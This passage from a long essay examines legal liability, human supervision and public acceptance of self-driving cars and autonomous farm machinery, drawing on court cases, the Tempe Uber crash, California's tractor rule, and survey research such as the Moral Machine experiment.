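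In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The verdict stands for now, but as of 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw it out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

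The punitive damages are relevant to Danaher's retribution gap because courts award them to punish. Here the jury punished a company for decisions that people in it had made about design and warnings. The verdict does not show whether punishing a company satisfies a grieving family as much as punishing a person.

### Back to the tractor

The same mistake has quite different legal consequences on a road and in a field. In both cases in the table, the vehicle swerves at a rock and kills someone. The field is private and has no footpath.

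| Rule | Self-driving car on a public road | Driverless tractor in a field |
|---|---|---|
| British insurance rule of 2018 | The insurer pays | Doesn't apply |
| Britain's 2024 Act, once in force | The company can lose its authorisation, and the person in the driving seat is usually immune | Doesn't apply |
| California's notices | The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours | Doesn't apply, but no worker may be in the danger zone |
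| EU directive | The maker pays if the car was defective | The maker pays if the tractor was defective |

If the farmer bought her tractor new in Germany in the spring of 2027, her family can sue the maker under the new law. Swerving at a rock in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The maker would also have to hand over the tractor's logs or face the same presumption. If the farmer had ignored a clear warning to stay 10 metres away, the court could reduce or refuse the payment.

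In England, her family could sue the maker under an older law, the product liability statute of 1987. It also doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it doesn't include the new directive's presumptions. In California, the answer would depend on whether she was an employee. If she was, her employer would have broken the rule about the danger zone, and an investigator would hardly need to look at the software.

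A Florida jury would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have saved her. That question is much easier to answer here than in Benavides, because the tractor could have stopped. There was also no reckless driver to take most of the responsibility. Engineers who designed a tractor to swerve without checking whether anyone was beside it, when it could have stopped, were careless, and it is fair to blame them or the managers who approved the design.

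If a careful maker's tractor swerved because of a fault that nobody could have discovered, nobody deserves blame, and the family might not be paid. Under the EU directive, a maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This is close to the case that worried Matthias. Makers will rarely be able to prove this, since engineers already know that vision software confuses rocks with animals. But when a maker does, the loss falls on the farmer's family unless their country has chosen to limit this defence or has a compensation scheme. Britain has solved the payment problem for self-driving cars on public roads by making the insurer pay regardless of fault. Extending that rule to private fields would cover the farmer too, and on the invented figures above it would cost each owner about 100 euros a year.

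## Would a human supervisor decide better?

Supervision, the main alternative to delegation, is meant to prevent harm, whereas insurance and criminal law deal with it afterwards. A person watches one or more machines, on the spot or remotely, and can stop or redirect them. The farmer who receives a picture from the mower may know things that no sensor can detect, such as that the neighbour's children are camping in the next field. Whether that knowledge helps depends largely on what the machine does while it waits for an answer.

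### How far a machine travels before anyone reacts

Suppose a remote supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice an alert, look at the picture and press a button. In that time, a tractor at 15 km/h travels about 21 metres and a car at 100 km/h about 139 metres.

Five seconds is a reasonable guess for how long a human supervisor would need to take over, judging by experiments on people in the driving seat. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, and averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without hurrying them. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 if they had been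 watching the road and 6.1 if they had been reading.

| Machine | 2.7 seconds | 5 seconds | 25.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard sprayer at 3.2 km/h | 2 m | 4 m | 23 m |
| Tractor at 15 km/h | 11 m | 21 m | 107 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 38 m | 69 m | 357 m |
| Car at 100 km/h | 75 m | 139 m | 714 m |

Drivers also need time to steer steadily after they take back the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that this took 35 to 40 seconds. A remote supervisor probably needs longer, because they have to work out which machine sent the alert and what is around it over a delayed video link.

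A supervisor therefore can't help when a child runs into the road or in front of a tractor. But a tractor can stop while it waits for the farmer to respond. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it stops from 15 km/h in just over 2 metres. Once it has stopped, the child is hardly less safe if the farmer takes five minutes to answer instead of five seconds.

A car on a motorway can stop from 100 km/h in about 48 metres if it brakes hard, but it is then standing in a lane where other cars arrive at 100 km/h, and their drivers need time to react too. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to judge for itself whether there is a gap in the traffic, so the supervisor would decide only what happens after the dangerous part is over.

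### When stopping does harm

City streets fall in between. A robotaxi that cannot find a way through roadworks can usually wait for advice without causing much harm, unless it is blocking an ambulance. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). California's new road rules let emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, Land Line reports. From July 2028, another state law will regulate where remote drivers are based and how they are licensed, and will require technicians who can go to a stranded car.

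Remote help can also fail when too many cars request it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from remote staff first. The company said afterwards that the surge in requests had caused delays and added to the congestion. Staff can also give a wrong answer, as when a remote worker in Austin told a Waymo car that a school bus wasn't signalling.

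Stopping can be dangerous on farms too. A sprayer that halts with its nozzles open drenches one patch of ground, a tractor may stop on a railway crossing, and a machine that waits for instructions in burning stubble will burn. But farmers and engineers can foresee most of these cases. The engineer can make the nozzles close whenever the wheels stop, and the farmer can personally drive the tractor over the crossing.

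### Watching for something that rarely happens

Supervisors also have to pay attention for hours while almost nothing goes wrong. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

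A mower that sends the farmer a picture to judge only when it detects something warm avoids this problem, because the farmer doesn't have to stare at a screen. But most of the pictures will show warm stones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

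This matters for the earlier calculation about a mower that sends pictures, which assumed that the farmer never misses a fawn. A look at the picture cost 50 cents, a stop 2 euros, and a fawn's death 400 euros. Asking was then the cheapest option for any probability p between about 0.13% and 75%. If the farmer misses 30% of fawns, the expected cost of asking in euros is

0.5 + p × (0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 2)

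and asking is the cheapest option only between about 0.18% and 1.2%. Above that, the mower should stop without giving the farmer a chance to wave it on. One heat image is easier to check than a cluttered scene, so the real miss rate may be well below 30%. Makers could also reduce it by adding pictures of known fawns, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

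Supervising several machines at once is less boring than supervising one, but some machines may have to wait for help. One person in a pickup truck can monitor up to eight orchard sprayers made by GUSS, a Californian manufacturer (Hampton (2025), in *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*). If each sprayer needed help once an hour for two minutes, the supervisor would be busy about a quarter of the time, so roughly one request in four would have to wait. A short wait does no harm because the sprayers move at about 2 mph and can stand still among the trees. They also pause automatically when they come within 30 feet of the supervisor's safety vest.

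### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car was doing about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then about 110 metres ahead, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 24 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from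 crossings.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, because the engineers had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and was relying on the safety driver to deal with emergencies.

Vasquez was looking down. The investigators concluded that her phone, which was streaming a television talent show, had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on another device. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked just after it. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

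They also criticised Uber. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether its drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

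### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

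One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly the plane with contradictory instrument readings. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

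The Tempe crash fits her description only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing what her employer paid her to do, so some blame seems fair. But engineers decided that the car would delay its braking, and managers decided that one person could watch the road alone for hours, decades after Mackworth had shown how badly people do this. None of these engineers or managers faced charges, so Vasquez also seems to have absorbed blame that belonged to them.

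Supervision can therefore appeal to a company even if it prevents few accidents. Dutch researchers heard something similar when they interviewed 33 people in farming and food, including growers, robot developers and insurers. A horticulture researcher said developers could already make robots more autonomous but often choose not to, because they worry about who would pay if a robot hurt a person or an animal or damaged a greenhouse. They make the robot depend on a user, and "that way this user is responsible for whatever happens".

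This is one person's account of other people's motives, and a developer might have better reasons for keeping a human involved. A simple test is whether the user can do anything useful. A farmer has real control when a stationary mower sends them a clear picture. If they have to tap "confirm" every ten minutes to keep a tractor running but can't see what is in front of it, they take the blame with very little control over what happens.

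Other people in the Dutch interviews wanted less supervision. An arable farmer said that a robot he had to keep checking would be a bad robot. An insurance representative described the safest manure robot as one that stands still whenever anything near it moves. Such a robot would hardly ever clean the floor in a barn full of cows, and the representative doubted that it would be much use to a farmer.

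### California's tractor rule

California requires more supervision of farm machines than any other American state. A rule from about 1960 required an operator at the controls of a moving tractor. The current wording dates from 1977 and covers all self-propelled farm equipment (Berg, 2022, *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*). When equipment follows a furrow at no more than 2 mph, the operator may instead be on the ground if they are within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of any workers nearby.

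In 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers asked the state to allow automated machines with nobody on board, as long as farmers followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused because there was very little safety data. The proposal would also have let manufacturers write their own safety rules.

Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up, offered much stricter conditions in its petition of December 2021. As the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2022) summarises them, a new tractor would work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board, then another 500 hours across all four seasons with a remote operator on site. A single close call would keep it from moving to the next stage. After both stages, it would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

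Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous work, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg, an official at Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, judged this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator. The formula used earlier for deaths supports his judgment, since 590 hours without an injury rules out only rates above about one injury in 200 hours. On that evidence alone, a tractor working 2,000 hours a year could still injure about ten people annually.

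The hours were also less informative than they looked. The trial was meant to show whether the tractor would avoid workers, but when Cal/OSHA staff visited in February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the test field. Shutske, a safety engineer who later advised the state, says that besides operating hours, regulators need to know what situations the machine encountered, how its safety functions performed and how many close calls it had.

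The board rejected Monarch's petition in June 2022. In April 2026, the company closed its headquarters and sold its technology to a competitor, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California’s wine industry*. An early customer called the tractors "actually quite dangerous" and said they had veered off straight paths and damaged his vines. This is only one customer's account, but it makes the board's request for more data look sensible.

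Farm groups argue that the rule keeps people in danger. Rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, and "if you can get the operator out of the seat, you're already saving lives", says Tim Bucher, whose company Agtonomy makes software for autonomous tractors (Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*). The rule can also hinder safer farming methods. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray. Agri-Pulse reports that Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls the situation absurd because the rule applies only to agriculture, so similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides.

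Labour advocates worry about the people working next to the machine and about job losses, which are outside Cal/OSHA's authority. A representative of the operating engineers' union wanted more information on accidents and near misses. Two board members with union ties had earlier criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trials, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

The farm groups are mostly talking about the driver's safety and the unions about the safety of everyone else in the field, so both can be right. Since a 2024 memo, farmers have been able to use driverless machines where no workers are present, which already keeps drivers out of danger in jobs such as spraying an empty orchard. The remaining dispute is about harvests and other work where people walk beside the machine. A driver there might hear a shout, but can't see behind the trailer. Nobody has shown whether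 a driver or a good set of cameras protects these workers better.

Agri-Pulse reports that Cal/OSHA's chief suggested starting with machines that weigh less than 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and move no faster than 2 mph. These limits would have excluded Monarch's 40-horsepower tractor. They make sense for fields that machines share with people, because a slow, light machine may do little damage even if its sensors fail and its supervisor is asleep.

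An advisory committee's staff later set out four options. The state could allow only small, slow machines around people, require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before sale, or leave the rule unchanged. Manufacturers feared that an approval process modelled on the one for cars could take nearly ten years. On 20 November 2025, the board declined to vote and told the committee to look for a faster solution (AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025)).

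Farm employers and state legislative leaders agreed on a compromise that would have allowed driverless equipment throughout agriculture and required reports of injuries, other incidents and lost jobs. The employment bill that passed on 31 August 2026 did not include it, apparently because of labour opposition, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026). The reports would have supplied some of the data that the unions and the board say they lack.

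The rule is still in effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists another stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026.

Some Californian authorities are extending on-site supervision to other machines. Since October 2026, businesses in the unincorporated parts of San Mateo County have needed a trained supervisor on the premises whenever a mobile robot works among customers, according to The National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*. This costs a shop very little, since staff are there anyway, but under the same rule a farm would have to pay someone just to watch a machine work a 200-hectare field at midnight.

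### A supervisor who need not watch

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines supervision of autonomous mobile machinery as remote and "non-permanent", so nobody has to watch the machine all the time. The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending danger and show completely and accurately where it is and what it is doing. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.

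The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. A farmer who sees a fawn in the picture from the mower can halt the mower, but can't steer it around the animal and carry on cutting. This limit seems sensible, because driving a heavy machine using a small and possibly delayed picture is itself dangerous.

The regulation also requires either an enclosed working area or sensors that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. It doesn't mention wild animals, so protecting fawns will be voluntary for manufacturers. The new requirements matter most for purpose-built field robots and mowers, because conventional tractors come under separate European rules.

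European engineers still have to decide how often the machine should refer decisions to its supervisor. If it does so too rarely, the supervisor has no real part in those decisions, but a farmer who has to rule on every molehill will start to approve everything without looking.

### What supervision costs

In *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (2022), Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues used a model of British arable farms to estimate the effect of a law requiring somebody on site 100% of the time. In the model, the law almost eliminated the economic benefit of autonomous machines for small and medium farms, and increased the advantage of large farms. An earlier version of the model had assumed that supervision would take 10% of the machine's working time.

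Shockley and colleagues (2022) studied similar rules for American grain farms, along with speed limits, and found that regulation could determine whether the machines were worth buying. Maritan and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, consider how much a farmer should supervise, since more supervision takes up the farmer's time and less leaves a stranded robot idle for longer.

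Constant supervision hurts small farms most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supervisor costs 20 euros an hour, a small robot works 1 hectare an hour, and a large tractor works 5. Constant supervision then costs 20 euros per hectare for the robot and 4 for the tractor. If one person may watch eight robots, the cost per hectare falls to 2.50 euros. Requiring one supervisor per machine would therefore push farmers towards large tractors, which do far more damage when they hit somebody.

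The same numbers give a rough idea of when constant supervision is worth the money. It costs 18 euros an hour more than supervision for 10% of the time. If a machine killed someone once in 10 million hours, roughly the death rate for American farm, forestry and fishing work, constant supervision would cost 180 million euros for each death it prevented, even if the supervisor never missed anything. If the machine were 100 times as dangerous, the cost would be 1.8 million euros, which many governments would consider well worth paying.

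Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for today's farm machines, so close supervision makes sense for a new model that works near people. It makes less sense once the model has worked safely for millions of hours. A rule could reduce the required supervision in stages, as Monarch proposed, provided the tests included the people the machine was supposed to avoid.

### Meaningful human control

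A human can be present without having much control, as in Tempe. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what they wanted instead, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
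2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A machine can meet both conditions without anyone standing by to stop it. A mower that reliably stops for fawns meets the first, because it responds to the farmer's reasons for sparing them even while the farmer is asleep. It also meets the second if the farmer knows how often it misses a fawn in dense grass and accepts responsibility for using it there.

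Uber's test car failed the first condition because its software didn't respond properly to a person crossing the road in an unexpected place. It probably also failed the second, because Vasquez was responsible for the car but had no say in how it braked, and the engineers who understood the braking delay left emergencies to her.

One objection to the theory is that people have different reasons. The farmer wants to finish before the rain, the walker on the footpath wants to get home unhurt, and the maker wants to sell mowers. A machine can't respond fully to all of them, and the first condition includes no rule for whose reasons should count most, so somebody still has to set the weights and thresholds discussed earlier. The theory is more useful for checking whether the people who claim to be in control understand the machine and whether their reasons affect what it does.

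A company could also satisfy the second condition only on paper, by sending a farmer on a training course and having her sign a form. Applying the theory would then lead to moral crumple zones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require real understanding. That is hard to verify, but a regulator could at least ask supervisors to predict what the machine will do in a dozen situations.

### Losing the skill to judge

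Even a machine that decides well might make people worse at deciding. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn moral judgement by practising it, much as they learn a craft. If machines take away the chances to practise, fewer people will develop the skill. Her examples are automated weapons, new media habits and care robots, but a similar argument applies to a farmer who no longer notices where the larks are nesting because the tractor drives itself.

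One reply is that driving gives people little practice of the kind Vallor has in mind, since a driver who swerves in half a second isn't deliberating. But ordinary driving does involve patience with cyclists and attention to children on the pavement, and passengers in a robotaxi practise neither. There seems to be no good evidence on whether this makes them less considerate elsewhere, though train passengers aren't noticeably less considerate than drivers.

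The worry is more serious for farming, because caring for animals is a large part of the work. One adviser in the Dutch interviews expected greenhouse growers to become managers who no longer handle plants or make daily decisions about them. A livestock farmer who no longer handled the animals might stop noticing when a cow is in pain. But machines can also free up time for this kind of attention, since a farmer who doesn't have to sit on a tractor until midnight can spend the evening with the cows. Vallor leaves open whether technology will weaken people's moral skills or strengthen them.

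Keeping a human supervisor doesn't necessarily preserve these skills. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the easy cases, which people learn from, and leaves them with the hard ones. A farmer who has mown the same meadow for 30 years can probably tell from a blurred heat image whether the warm spot is where deer usually leave their fawns. The farmer's daughter, who has only supervised the mower, may have to guess. She would learn more by going out at dawn with the drone and carrying the fawns to the wood herself.

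## Do people accept machines that make such decisions, and should that count?

Many people want a human to make life-and-death decisions even when a machine would decide equally well. Bigman and Gray measured this preference in nine online studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In the driving study, 242 Americans and Canadians read about a new car model. Half read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions, and the other half read that a computer program would. They rated how acceptable that arrangement was on a scale from 1 to 5.

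The human driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the human driver would give the higher rating about 87% of the time. Some of the other studies used the same scale for decisions about parole, surgery and missile strikes.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Effect size (d) |
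|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery after which a child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The driving program scored higher than any other machine in the table, only slightly below the middle of the scale. Much of the gap between it and human drivers arose because people were so comfortable with human drivers, and nobody in the study saw crash statistics. But people also preferred the human surgeon when the operation succeeded, so fear of a bad result can't fully explain the preference for humans.

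Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making these decisions partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. Participants who rated a machine lower on these abilities also tended to find its decisions less acceptable, but that is only a correlation. In a more direct test, a medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions. People credited it with slightly more feeling but were not clearly more willing to let it decide.

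People were more accepting when the machine only gave advice. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide about the surgery after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 4 wanted the computer to decide. A mower that sends the farmer a picture and waits for a decision is close to the arrangement most people chose, although none of the studies covered farms or animals.

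Evidence of the computer's skill also made people more willing to accept it, but only when they could compare it directly with a doctor. If both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer. If the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no clear difference, even though everyone read that doctors average 75%. Someone who sees a robotaxi drive past has no side-by-side comparison either, so good crash statistics may do little for public opinion unless people see them next to the figures for human drivers.

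### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

People can approve of a machine's moral rule and still not want to own the machine. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 Americans in total. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

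The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and to rate how likely they would be to buy each of two cars. On a scale up to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Participants still rated the second car as more moral, and in a further survey they were happy for other people to have it.

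Most people surveyed opposed a law requiring every self-driving car to follow the rule that people say is right. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology.

For example, suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year in some country, and the rule on sacrificing passengers would save 5 more. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, the rule would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 lives lost to the delay.

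It is much less certain that such a rule would delay anything. The respondents had to imagine their own deaths, and sometimes a relative's, in a kind of car that hardly any of them could have ridden in. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinions might change. Robotaxi passengers now pay for trips without choosing how the car divides risk, and probably few of them know how it does. A more useful survey today would ask whether passengers would accept a trip that took 20 seconds longer so that the car could give cyclists more room. That choice comes up on ordinary trips, and few people seem likely to refuse.

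### Forty million answers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of public opinion on cases where harm is unavoidable. Its website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors 13 accidents in which a driverless car could stay on course or swerve, with different victims depending on the choice. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

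The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, meaning that they were spared about three times in four when the two were set against each other. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed with age, education, sex, income, politics or religion.

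The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. A more serious problem is that they had to choose a victim, so someone who thought a person's sex should not affect the car's choice had no way to say so.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether 2,352 people from Britain and the United States would answer differently if they could choose equal treatment. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. In a separate study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that ignored personal features over one that used them.

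Awad and colleagues replied that the third option, "treat equally", sounded better than it was because, unlike the other two, it did not mention killing, even though somebody would still die. They also had evidence from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state how much each factor should count. Many of these visitors still favoured the young, but most wanted social status to make no difference, even though their earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices. This may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved the relevant slider.

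Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. They gave 102 people concrete rules instead: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table compares their results with two versions of the question Bigman and Gray asked.

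| Wording of the impartial option | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring sex was high no matter how the researchers worded the question. Support for ignoring age fell as the question became more explicit about what the car would do. The samples differ and the last one is small, but the table suggests that surveys can't settle whether a car should favour children. Germany's ban on using age therefore conflicts with some measures of public opinion and agrees with others.

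Staying on course was the most popular of the three concrete rules, with 76% support. It is also the closest to having a car brake in its own lane for everyone. Bigman and Gray's participants did want cars to consider how many people would die, which the German ethics commission left open.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that three members of the Moral Machine team helped propose a system that would automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes. LaCroix objects that comparing a machine's choices with survey data shows only how closely the machine matches average opinion, not how ethical it is.

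He is right, and the result on social status shows the problem. A car trained on visitors' clicks would learn to favour the rich, which most of the same visitors rejected when asked directly. A real vote on the rules would be better than a prediction from clicks, because people could hear objections before they decided and a constitution could protect minorities from the result.

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, worry about the project's effect on public opinion. Their concern is reasonable, because the website showed each visitor 13 cars about to kill someone and no ordinary journeys.

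### Whom do people blame?

Acceptance may also depend on how people assign blame after a crash. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans, but much of the variation seems to come from whether a human could have intervened.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with two drivers, one in control and one ready to step in. In some stories, both made a mistake because the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to react. When one driver was human and the other a machine, people rated the human's blame 13 to 17 points higher than the machine's. They rated the blame of the machine and its maker together at 76 when the machine drove alone, 60 when it had a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup. When only one of the two drivers had made a mistake, people blamed that driver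 about equally whether it was human or machine.

People can blame a human even when they realise that person could do little. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that readers held the driver mainly responsible although they accepted that the driver's awareness and ability to intervene had deteriorated, including when unintentional mind wandering had caused this. The finding supports Elish's account of moral crumple zones with experimental evidence. Earlier studies found that blame shifts to the vehicle or its maker if the car has no pedals, steering wheel or other means of taking over.

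Awad and colleagues feared that juries would go too easy on the makers of partly automated cars. But a jury can blame the driver more and still punish the company, as the Benavides jury did with Tesla.

Several studies have found that people judge a machine driving alone more harshly than a human driver. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about a driver's mistake, and those who read about a machine assigned more blame. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found the same with 2,647 people when they left out the details of the accident. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people also held the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash.

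In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference; their participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. People may assume the worst about machines when they know little about what happened, but that can't explain the responses to the six stories, each of which described a mistake. Even when another driver causes a crash, people may imagine that a human controlling the driverless car would have avoided it. Robotaxi companies could therefore lose public support over collisions like the recent ones in Dallas and Los Angeles, in which another car hit a pedestrian first.

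None of these experiments involved a tractor, but if the pattern carries over, people will mostly blame the maker when an unsupervised tractor injures someone. If the farmer had a stop button on a phone, people will mostly blame the farmer, and they might do so even if the farmer had no time to react.

Blame experiments help companies predict a jury's reaction and help governments decide whether to leave the rules to juries, but they don't show who deserves blame. If anything, they are a reason to set out responsibilities in law before an accident, as Britain has started to do.

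### Polls, and what a ride changes

Many Americans have been wary of driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 26% thought their widespread use would be good for society, 44% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure. Most (63%) said they wouldn't want to ride in one. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to. Robotaxis have spread to many more cities since, so opinion may have shifted.

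Waymo can sell half a million rides a week despite these attitudes. Even if each ride carried a different person, the passengers would be a small minority of the people who live in the areas it serves, so most residents could still disapprove of the taxis.

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident in the technology than people who haven't, according to surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power. Riding probably reassures some people, but those who already trusted the cars were also more likely to get in. A better test would be to offer free rides to randomly chosen residents and compare their opinions with those of people who got none.

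Encountering self-driving cars as a pedestrian or cyclist may also affect whether people accept them. In *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Penmetsa and colleagues analysed a survey of people in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing the cars. Pedestrians and cyclists who had shared the road with them expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. This is encouraging, but expecting the cars to be safe is different from agreeing to their presence, and these test cars had safety drivers on board.

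### What farmers and the public want from field robots

Opinions about farm robots depend more on what the machines look like and what they do to food, animals and the land than on unavoidable deaths. In the Dutch interviews about farm robots, a trade association representative said that when a farmer sprays, the public sees an enormous tractor with an arm up to 32 metres wide, releasing what looks like poison. The representative thought smaller, lower and less frightening machines would help tremendously.

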